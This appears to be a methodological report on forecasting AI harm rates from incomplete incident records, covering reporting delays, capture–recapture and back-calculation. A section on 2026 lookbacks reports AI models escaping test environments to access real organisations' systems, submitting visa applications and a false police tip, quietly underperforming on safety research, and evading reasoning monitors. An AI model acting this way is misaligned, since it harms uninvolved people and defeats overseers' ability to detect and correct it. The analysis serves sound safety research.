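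Uncertainty about π raises the estimate too. Suppose the forecaster with the 2% prior thinks π is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Using the average of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.41%. But an empty record is more likely if few harms are recorded, so seeing one raises the probability that π is 0.2 from 50% to 74%. Weighting the estimates for the two values of π by their updated probabilities gives 0.65%.

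Zhao and colleagues warn that forecasters often choose a prior for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions they can't justify. This may do little harm when many failures are on record, but when there are none, the result depends heavily on those assumptions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) raises the same objection for robots that have had few or no catastrophic failures.

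One remedy is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and then uses the prior that fits that belief and gives the least favourable result. This can require far more evidence. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), software had to handle 4,602 demands without failure under a standard prior, but about 47,000 to 52,000 under a conservative one.

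The same work discusses what to do after developers repair a fault. Keeping the old failure in the data and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count at zero. If forecasters restart the count after every AI incident, their data will never include a past failure.

### "It is widely used and nothing has happened"

People often argue that an AI system must be safe because it has been in wide use without any known harm. The argument needs all of these premises:

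1. The past use could have caused the harm in question.
2. If it had, someone would have noticed the harm and connected it with the system.
3. The case would have entered the record that the forecaster checked.
4. It would have done so by now.
5. Future use will resemble past use, with a similar version of the system.
6. The highest rate that fits the empty record is low enough to count as safe.

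Wide use supports only the first premise, and only if it includes situations where the harm could occur. A chatbot's millions of conversations about recipes are no evidence of how it answers people in a crisis.

There is often little reason to expect that someone will notice an AI harm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 19 of 36 public AI incidents as silent failures. Average detection times ranged from minutes or hours for infrastructure failures to months for the slowest type. These averages include only incidents that someone eventually found. Companies' own monitoring also has gaps. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the runs behind two cases it disclosed, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. If monitors cover a fifth of a system's activity and nobody else is watching, π can't be much above 0.2.

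The forecaster's source can also omit harms that people noticed, as the AI Incident Database omitted many of California's collisions. Abraham and colleagues therefore do not treat months without a listed incident as evidence that nothing happened.

These weaknesses make an empty record less useful for telling a dangerous tool, which causes harm at a rate of 1% a year, from a safer one at 0.1%. If every harm in 700 system-years were recorded, an empty record would be about 540 times as likely for the safer tool as for the dangerous one. With an effective exposure of 392 system-years it is 34 times as likely, and with 196 only 6 times. The empty record favours the safer tool in every case, but a ratio of 6 to 1 might not change the mind of a forecaster who had good reason to suspect danger.

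A lack of reported harms is good evidence of a low rate when reporting delays are short, detection is good, and most of the exposure happened long enough ago for any harms to have been reported. Suppose delivery robots drive 3 million miles in a year without a reported collision, the law requires reports within ten days, and inspectors check that companies comply. Almost every collision would be on record, so the upper limit on the collision rate is about one per million miles. Whether that rate is safe enough depends on how severe the collisions would be. The collision record provides no evidence about whether the robots' cameras invade people's privacy.

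### Why dates can't show how many harms are missing

A forecaster can't estimate π, the share of harms that eventually enter the record, from the delays in the database, because π affects how many harms are recorded but not the delays among them. Suppose one tool causes harm at a rate of 1% a year and every case eventually enters the record, while another causes harm at 2% a year and only half of the cases do. If the delays are the same, the two databases will look alike however long the forecaster waits.

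Harms that take longer to surface than the record has existed also make the base rate hard to estimate. A three-year-old database could contain the same data whether every harm surfaces within three years or half of them take ten. The true rate would be twice as high in the second case.

### Estimating the missing share

The most direct way to find π is to audit a random sample of a system's output. Suppose a company's tool makes a million decisions, and the record contains 400 harmful ones. An auditor checks 1,000 decisions at random and finds five that caused harm, which suggests about 5,000 in total and a π of 8%. Because five is a small count, the true total could reasonably be anywhere from 1,600 to 11,700, which puts π between about 3% and 25%. The sample has to be random, since an auditor who checks only complaints will overestimate the rate of harm. Even a random audit will miss harms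 that leave no trace in the files.

Mandatory filings can provide a much fuller count. Mengesha and colleagues used the crash reports that US law requires for automated vehicles. Crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles.

The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which was extrapolated from figures for the largest company, Waymo. The calculation uses the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either alone would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, so the fall does not depend on that choice. Some crashes may also appear in more than one report.

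Rates based on news reports are harder to interpret. Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had 1.67 vehicle incidents per million autonomous miles in California, and compared this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Besides the differences in coverage already described, the comparison depends on the share of crashes each source captures. If the news covers one in five automated-vehicle crashes and the police record half of ordinary crashes, the true rates would be about 8.4 and 4.2 per million miles, and the rate for automated vehicles would be higher than for human drivers instead of lower.

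Surveys can help when victims know they have been harmed. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. They therefore multiply complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams by about 20, which gives around 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover many kinds of fraud. People who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose $30, which would make the multiplier too high.

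### Overlap between databases

If two databases collect incidents independently, their overlap shows how many both have missed. Suppose database A lists 60 harms, database B lists 40, and 20 are in both. A contains half of B's harms, so it probably contains about half of all harms, which makes 120 in total. The general formula for this method, called capture–recapture, is:

- estimated total = (number in A × number in B) ÷ number in both

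Together the two databases list 80 different harms, or 67% of the estimated total.

The method has changed base rates in medicine. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) studied ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Correcting for missed cases raised the yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those who had deployed, and from 0.38 to 0.44 among the others. This increased the ratio of the two rates from 1.5 to 1.7. The result depends on the model, though. The corrected rate corresponds to 53 cases in the deployed group, while five other models estimated 40 to 45.

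Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on largely overlapping sources, so a story in one is more likely to be in the other. Suppose there are 100 newsworthy harms, of which each database lists 60%, and 900 obscure ones, of which each lists 2%. Each database then lists 78 harms, and about 36 are in both. The formula gives a total of about 167 instead of the true 1,000, even though the databases collected independently within each group. The estimate also leaves out harms that no newspaper would cover.

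Failing to match duplicate records has the opposite effect. If researchers overlook five of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 120 to 160. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases, their instructions were to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. This rule makes sense for building a list, but it would raise a capture–recapture estimate.

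Estimates based on the overlap between two lists can vary widely, as lists of government AI systems show. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compared national inventories of these systems with a transnational list. For Norway, 48 systems were in both sources, or 73.8% of the transnational list's Norwegian entries and 26.8% of the national inventory. Those shares imply that the lists had about 65 and 179 systems. The estimated total is then 242, and the two lists together contain 81% of it. The same calculation for France gives a total of about 560, of which the lists contain only a third. Norway's government may be better than France's at recording its systems, or the compilers of the transnational list may have copied from Norway's inventory, which would make the estimated total too low.

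The recorded share also depends on whether the forecaster counts victims or incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a form of capture–recapture that allows for some dependence between sources. It estimated that records include 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, since large disasters are more likely to be recorded. An AI database may similarly include most victims of a given fault while missing most of the small incidents.

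### How small losses multiply

Without outside evidence on the total, a forecaster can roughly estimate π from the series of filters Mengesha and colleagues describe. The table shows how many of 1,000 harms remain after each filter, assuming that each one passes 80% of the harms that reach it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is detectable and someone notices it | 800 |
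| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 640 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 512 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 410 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 328 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 262 |

Each filter removes a fifth of the harms that reach it, so only 26% of harms enter the database. If one filter let every harm through, that share, π, would rise only to 33%. Small errors in the estimated pass rates also compound. If the true pass rate at every filter could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, π could range from 12% to 53%.

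Each pass rate must be measured among harms that got through the earlier filters. Harms that have already attracted attention are probably easier to report, so multiplying pass rates for harms in general could underestimate π.

Different harms need different values of π. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm likely to enter a database: a US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral. Bias cases that people pursue in court have a moderate chance, and slow harms to people with few resources have a low one. If 95% of viral chatbot harms pass each filter, 74% enter the database. If 50% of harms from a biased credit model pass each filter, fewer than 2% do. If the database held equal numbers of both, about 47 times as many credit harms as chatbot harms would have occurred.

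### Estimating harm from chatbot conversations

In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm without relying on an incident count. They counted harmful responses only in conversations where US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so their measures of harm and exposure covered the same conversations.

They estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. To estimate how many were at risk, they applied OpenAI's figure for its own weekly users, about 0.15% of whom show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, to all chatbots. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gave the yearly totals mentioned earlier, which imply that the share of bad responses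 fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

The fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's results for its own models. More users would raise both the number of harmful conversations and the total, so the harmful share would stay about the same. The tests also used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The direction of the change is more credible than its size, if other companies' chatbots improved too.

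The incident databases were of little use for measuring this harm. A language model estimated that the 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, compared with two cases in 2024. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that summarised many cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate incidents remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

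### When to decline to estimate

Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for harm and for exposure into four tiers. Confidence in the resulting rate cannot exceed confidence in the weaker of these two sets of evidence.

| Tier | Method | Example from their cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Chatbots and self-harm |
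| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors |
| 4 | Decline to estimate | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

They decline to estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree. For example, if a database lists five harms and the share of harms it records (π) could be anywhere from 0.5% to 80%, the true number could be between about 6 and 1,000. They would give no estimate because that range spans a factor of 160.

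Facial recognition shows why such a rule is useful. Documented wrongful arrests in the US number only a few a year, while seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years. Dividing the arrests by the federal searches would not give a meaningful error rate, because state and local police do most of this work and nobody has a full count of their searches.

Under a separate rule, the paper's software does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches in the incident database. The two chatbot incidents from 2024 fall below that minimum, but the paper still cites the rise from two to twelve as consistent with its other estimates.

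Even if a forecaster doesn't estimate the total number of harms, the recorded cases set a minimum, as long as each entry describes a real harm and none is counted twice. The forecaster can also predict how many cases the database will list, as FIRST does for software flaws.

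## Extrapolating a trend when search effort or reporting rules change

Suppose an AI harm happens 100 times a year, and people take two years on average to discover each case. At any time, about 200 cases are undiscovered. People also discover 100 cases a year, so the record correctly shows a flat trend.

Suppose 100 harms occur each year and people discover 100 each year. If search then improves and the average delay falls to one year, people will discover about 163 cases over the next year, a rise of 63%, although there is no more harm than before. A forecaster who extrapolates that rise would expect 266 discoveries the year after. Discoveries would instead fall to 123, then 109, and slowly return to 100.

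The calculation assumes exponential delays. With a mean delay of one year, the backlog t years after the change is 100 + 100e^(−t), and discoveries run at that same yearly rate. Adding them up over the first year gives 100 + 100 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 163. Two simpler formulas give the size of the whole surge:

- backlog = harms per year × mean lag
- extra discoveries = harms per year × (old mean lag − new mean lag)

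In this example, the extra discoveries total 100 × (2 − 1) = 100, with 63 in the first year and 23 in the second. Correcting the counts with a method that assumes a stable delay doesn't help, because the delay changed.

The formulas cover only harms that someone would have discovered eventually. If better search also uncovers 50 harms a year that would otherwise never have been found, recorded discoveries settle permanently at 150 a year instead of 100.

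### The laboratory lookbacks of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own past security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

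When Anthropic published the report on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the lookback, these incidents might never have been recorded.

In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic said that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

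Milder cases came out a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, says that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. One form was an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a model also submitted 20 US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of the applications when reviewers found the activity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

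| Case | Began | Anthropic found it | Public | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, the fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| Unauthorised access, the earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Visa applications | May (1) and August (19) | By 8 October | 9 October | Under 6 months for the first |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days |

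A chart of the cases by disclosure date would show none in the first half of 2026 and a burst from July to October, mostly because of when people searched. The same cases are spread from January to August when charted by onset date.

Some of these dates could still change. In September, US Rep. Casar's office asked in a letter, for the second time, whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen anomalous activity before 23 July. If someone had seen it and understood it, the detection lag was shorter than the table shows and the delay before disclosure was longer.

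News-based databases can also distort a trend by dating events late or counting them twice. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the AIM database, is dated 1 September but describes events from April to July. It mentions security changes that Anthropic had announced the day before in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AIM groups only articles published within a few days of an event, so this entry may well duplicate an earlier one about the July report.

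Observers disagreed about what the July disclosures meant. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The software developer Willison (2026) called them "something of a pattern", though he also noted that OpenAI's case had prompted Anthropic to check its logs. Because the first disclosure prompted the search that led to the second, the nine-day gap is poor evidence of a sudden rise in incidents. It is better evidence that such incidents were already happening unnoticed at more than one company. Bot Mutiny also relays a report that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a test in May, which Google disclosed in September only after a newspaper asked about it.

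### What a known denominator adds

Unlike news reports, Anthropic's first lookback included the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. If the incidents were independent, the 95% range for the rate is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

A lookback also lets the forecaster use the logs to date the start of each incident instead of relying on a journalist's date. It can find harms that the victims never noticed. A lookback that finds nothing is some evidence that harms were rare, whereas a month without news stories may only mean that nobody looked.

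Three incidents are still too few to show a trend. If the underlying rate had not changed, a second lookback over another 141,006 runs would find no incidents about 5% of the time. Even a fall from three to zero would therefore be only moderately strong evidence of improvement.

Estimating a trend also requires a denominator for each period. The July report gives the total number of runs but not the number in each month. The same problem affects the count of visa forms, which rose from one in May to 19 in August. August may have had many more tests, or a few runs may have submitted several forms each. Dividing by the number of forms, runs or websites visited could give three different growth rates.

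The denominator should include only runs in which the harm could have happened. The wider search deliberately included many kinds of transcript, and its first stage found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the 481 million. Dividing four incidents by all 481 million therefore gives a misleadingly low rate of about 8 per billion, roughly 1/2,500 of the July figure.

A much higher rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent). The institute tested one model on one challenge and deliberately gave it internet access. It also reported a broader class of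 actions than unauthorised access. Neither 21% nor 2.1 per 100,000 is a general rate of misbehaviour, and a forecaster should use whichever set of tests is more like the use being forecast.

Even a search of complete logs can miss cases. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A stronger check would be to have staff who didn't design the search hide 50 realistic examples in the logs. If the search finds 40 of them, it probably catches about 80% of similar incidents, and the forecaster can divide the number of real incidents found by 0.8 to estimate the total.

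The search can also find only what it was designed to look for. The finding of "no others of similar severity" could be true despite the visa forms and the false tip, because Anthropic considers them much less severe. A forecaster who compares two lookbacks needs to know that both used the same definition.

Future counts will also reflect the response to these incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Suppose such changes cut the number of risky runs by 80%, while better monitoring raises the share of incidents found from 40% to 80%. Recorded incidents would fall by 60% (0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of the earlier count), even if the models behave exactly as before in each risky run.

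### Media attention and fatigue

Most public records of AI harms depend on what journalists choose to cover and are not followed by a later search for missed cases. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is news the first time but probably not the hundredth. Coverage can therefore rise when a kind of harm is new and fall once editors lose interest, while the harm keeps growing.

Suppose a harm grows by 50% each year, from 100 cases to 150 and then 225. Newspapers cover 20% of the cases in year 1, 40% in year 2, when the subject is fashionable, and 20% again in year 3. The recorded counts are 20, 60 and 45 cases. They triple and then fall by a quarter, and neither change is close to the true 50% growth.

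Comparing several sources can expose some changes in search effort or reporting rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, plots the ratio of incidents to use for frontier AI and tests the result by leaving out one or two components at a time. If the trend disappears without one database, that database may have changed its methods. But leaving out sources can't reveal a bias they all share, such as a general rise in press interest in AI.

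The report also argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. That may be true, but the worst incident on a longer list tends to be more severe even if the typical incident stays the same. If 1 in 1,000 incidents is fatal, a list of 100 has about a 10% chance of including a death, and a list of 2,000 has an 86% chance. The share of incidents above a fixed level of severity is a better measure than the severity of the worst one. Lawsuits are also filed after the harm occurs, so the year of a suit is a poor guide to when severe harm began.

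### New reporting duties

Governments are starting to require companies to report AI incidents. The rules cover different companies and take effect at different times, so each could cause a separate jump in the number of recorded incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, for serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths (10) and disruption of critical infrastructure (2) | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
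| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, for serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Duty applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, for critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, for safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
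| US federal task force | All AI companies, for security incidents | Unclear | Announced in October 2026 |

*The National Law Review* reported the European postponement in July 2026, when the amendment took effect. The high-risk rules depend on how a system is used, so they cover different incidents than the laws aimed at the largest models do.

The federal demand followed directly from the lookbacks. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the first "action" of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The force described reporting as an obligation, but Aydogan notes that its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In November, according to Emergent's *White House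 Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. If companies believe that promise, it could raise the number of reports more than a threat would. The source is a software vendor's news page, so this is a reason to watch for a change in reporting rather than assume one.

A reporting deadline can do little when discovery is slow, as the false police tip shows. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine or ten to tell the Philadelphia police, who called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the police's date, 7 October, while Anthropic gives 8 October.) A 15-day deadline would have made no difference, and a 72-hour deadline would have saved about a week.

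A false tip would probably not need reporting in California, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The law's coverage also depends on a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may need fewer operations than that to build a model as capable as one that exceeds the threshold today. Reports could then fall because the law covers fewer models.

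The public may see little of what companies report. SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. Those summaries could add a batch of incidents to the public record in a single day, like the bulk uploads in the conflict database.

The forecaster should split the series at the date a new reporting rule takes effect. Suppose a database lists 20 harms in 2025, 30 in 2026, 110 in 2027 and 165 in 2028, and a new reporting duty began in January 2027. The count doubles annually on average, but it grows by only half from 2025 to 2026 and from 2027 to 2028. If harm also grew by half from 2026 to 2027, the new duty multiplied the count by about 2.4, which accounts for the rest of that year's 3.7-fold jump.

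This calculation fails if the trend in harm also changed in the year of the law, which is quite possible when a law responds to a run of incidents. Counting only cases that also appeared in the news reduces the reporting duty's effect on the series but does not remove it, because journalists read official reports too.

### Failures that monitors miss

If models' failures become harder to see, the share of harms found can fall even as search effort rises. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have caught every incident in the test except the Claude Mythos 5 incident from the July report, which they would have missed because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment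 was simulated.

If more capable models are also better at misleading monitors, recorded incidents could fall even as the models behave worse. A company that replaces its monitor should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. If the old monitor finds 20 incidents in a month and the new one finds 35 in the same logs, multiplying the counts from before the switch by 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75, puts them roughly on the new scale, provided the earlier incidents were of the same kinds.

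### Detection lag compared with AI progress

METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and a model counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds at them half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

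A doubling every 3.6 months is one every 110 days. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days from the start of a harm to its record date, and a quarter of their cases took more than 485 days. So:

- 117 ÷ 110 = 1.1 doublings, or tasks about twice as long
- 485 ÷ 110 = 4.4 doublings, or tasks about 21 times as long

Trout and colleagues use a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of tasks the best models can handle. At that rate, task length doubles about once between the start of the harm and the record date for the typical incident, and about four times over a lag of 485 days. A lag that stays the same in days covers more AI progress as progress speeds up. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. At that slower rate, 485 days would span only 2.3 doublings.

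The comparison with task length shows how out of date an incident may be, but it can't be used as a multiplier for the rate of harm. A model that can work for a day instead of an hour has more chances to do damage, though it may also make fewer mistakes per hour. Many organisations also keep using old models, so the system that causes harm next year may not be one of next year's best.

### Whether old incidents are still informative

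Trout and colleagues argue that frontier AI changes too fast for insurers' usual approach of collecting data on losses and refining a model, so actuarial models would always lag behind. The strongest reason to agree is that new abilities create new kinds of failure, and old incidents contain no evidence about these. Anthropic did not anticipate the incidents of 2026 from its testing before release, even though it had seen milder versions of the same behaviour.

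But some causes last longer than any one model. The four unauthorised-access incidents between January and July involved four different Claude models, but all happened in test environments from the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. Someone who had found the January incident in January would have had good reason to expect more, even with newer models. Flawed datasets, poor complaint procedures and staff who trust a score too much can also persist from one model to the next.

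Old incidents are therefore most useful when the forecaster separates the cause in the surroundings from the cause in the model. For the model, it is possible to rerun the old situation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A rough adjustment is:

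- new rate = old rate × (newer model's failure rate in the test ÷ older model's failure rate)

An old rate of 8 incidents per 100,000 runs would become 8 × 30 ÷ 80, or 3 per 100,000. This assumes that models behave in the simulation as they do in real life, and Anthropic is cautious about that assumption. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions, they had first said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach for insurance, using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices.

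Without such tests, a forecaster can give older evidence less weight, for example by halving its weight for each year of age. The same discount has to apply to both harms and exposure, because discounting only the old harms would make the rate look lower than it was.

Discounting by age conflicts with the correction for late reports. Recent use is relevant but its harms are mostly undiscovered, while older use has a fuller record but says less about today's systems. Suppose that discovery takes one year on average, with exponential delays, and relevance halves every year. The weight of use from u years ago is then:

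- weight = (1 − e^(−u)) × 0.5^u

The best evidence is about eleven months old, and it has only 32% of the weight that evidence from current use would have if the record were complete. If relevance halves every 3.6 months instead, the best evidence is about four months old and has 13% of that weight. When progress is fast and discovery is slow, so little usable evidence remains that the forecast will depend mostly on the prior.

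### Separating more harm from more finding

In the opening example, a shorter delay raised discoveries from 100 to 163. An increase in harm could have caused the same rise, but the number of new harms per year would have had to jump from 100 to about 397, because most new harms stay hidden for the first year when the mean delay is two years.

| | Before | Faster finding | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
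| Harms that begin each year | 100 | 100 | 397 |
| Discoveries in the first year after the change | 100 | 163 | 163 |
| Share of those that began before that year | 79% | 77% | 48% |
| Discoveries in the second year | 100 | 123 | 255 |

When a harm usually takes years to surface, a near-quadrupling of discoveries within a few months suggests that the search for it changed, unless there is reason to think the harm itself grew that much.

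As with software flaws, the ages of cases when they are discovered are another clue to whether harm has increased or cases are being found faster. A forecaster can check these ages at once if the record includes onset dates. If harm has increased, newly discovered cases are younger. If cases are being found faster, their ages barely change at first, though a search that concentrates on old files makes them older. Ages can mislead if the new search covers only recent records.

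Waiting a year is the clearest way to tell the two explanations apart, since discoveries fall to 123 if search improved and rise to 255 if harm is growing. But search may improve again during that year, and repeated improvements could look like continuing growth in harm.

When waiting is impossible, it can help to compare the trend with reports of another harm that the same people search for, but whose true frequency is known from another source. Suppose that news reports of chatbot fraud rise from 30 to 90, while reports of minor robotaxi collisions rise from 40 to 80. Mandatory filings show that the number of collisions stayed the same, so journalists probably covered twice the share of them. If the share of fraud cases they covered also doubled, fraud grew by half (3 ÷ 2 = 1.5). However, attention to the two subjects may not have changed by the same proportion.

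The most convincing test is to search both periods the same way. A company could draw 100,000 random logs from 2025 and 100,000 from 2026, mix them, and have the same reviewers check them without seeing the dates. If they find 40 harms from 2025 and 44 from 2026, chance could easily explain the difference, even if the public record doubled. If they find 40 and 80, harm per log very probably rose. The forecaster then multiplies the growth in harm per log by the growth in use to get the growth in total harm. The test works only for harms that leave a trace in the logs, and only if the company kept both years' logs equally well.

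Often none of these tests is possible, and people argue instead that a biased record can still show a correct trend because the bias is the same every year. In the earlier formula for apparent growth, the recorded share does cancel out if it is constant.

If a database records 5% of harms one year and 10% the next, its count doubles even if the number of harms stays the same. Very incomplete databases are the most vulnerable to this distortion because their coverage has the most room to grow. An increase in the recorded share from 20% to 31% would explain the whole 55% rise in Stanford HAI's figures for 2025.

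Better recording can raise a database's count only until every harm is recorded. If an audit shows that the database recorded at least 10% of harms in its first year, better recording alone can multiply the count by ten at most. If the count rose 15-fold, the number of harms must have grown by at least half, assuming that the database contains no false or duplicate entries.

The argument is also stronger over long periods. If the recorded share doubles over ten years, it adds about 7% a year to apparent growth, which matters little for a harm growing by 50% a year, but a doubling within one year also doubles that year's count. AI incident records are mostly too short for a ten-year trend, and the lookbacks and new reporting rules of 2026 make it especially hard to assume a stable share for that year.

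## Writing a forecast and checking it later

Epidemiologists had to forecast AIDS, variant CJD and mesothelioma cases while most future patients still felt well. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened and see how well people can forecast a harm that is mostly hidden.

### AIDS and back-calculation

HIV infection usually takes years to cause AIDS, so the AIDS cases that US doctors diagnosed in 1985 mostly came from infections several years earlier. In 1986, Brookmeyer and Gail used this delay to estimate how many people had already caught the virus. Their method, back-calculation, needs the number of diagnoses in each period and the distribution of the delay from infection to diagnosis. As *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* explains, analysts then look for the past infections that best account for the diagnoses, using this relationship:

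- expected diagnoses in a period = the sum, over that period and all earlier ones, of infections × share diagnosed after that delay

The same arithmetic works for an AI database that gives only report dates. Suppose that people report half of all harms in the year they begin, 30% a year later and 20% the year after that. The database received 50 reports in year 1, 130 in year 2 and 280 in year 3. The number of harms that began each year is then:

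- year 1: 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100
- year 2: (130 − 0.3 × 100) ÷ 0.5 = 200
- year 3: (280 − 0.3 × 200 − 0.2 × 100) ÷ 0.5 = 400

So 700 harms have begun, and people have reported 460 of them. They will report 160 of the other 240 in year 4 and the remaining 80 in year 5, even if no new harm begins.

Unlike a nowcast, back-calculation doesn't need the onset date of each case, but it does need reporting delays from another source, and its estimate depends heavily on them. If people actually report 25% of harms in the first year, 35% in the second and 40% in the third, the same reports imply 904 harms, of which 444 are still hidden instead of 240.

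Back-calculation is weakest for the most recent period. AIDS diagnoses reveal almost nothing about the latest infections, because very few people develop AIDS within a year or two of infection. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium* therefore also uses the stage of illness at diagnosis. It assumes a median of ten years from infection to diagnosis for people who already have AIDS, and three months for people whose infection is visibly recent. A database of AI harms could support the same kind of estimate if its editors recorded how long each harm had existed when someone discovered it.

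Researchers can also check the result against separate data. *When Did HIV Incidence Peak in Harare, Zimbabwe?* worked back from deaths to infections, calculated how many people should then have been living with the virus, and compared that number with independent estimates. A random audit could provide a similar check for AI harms.

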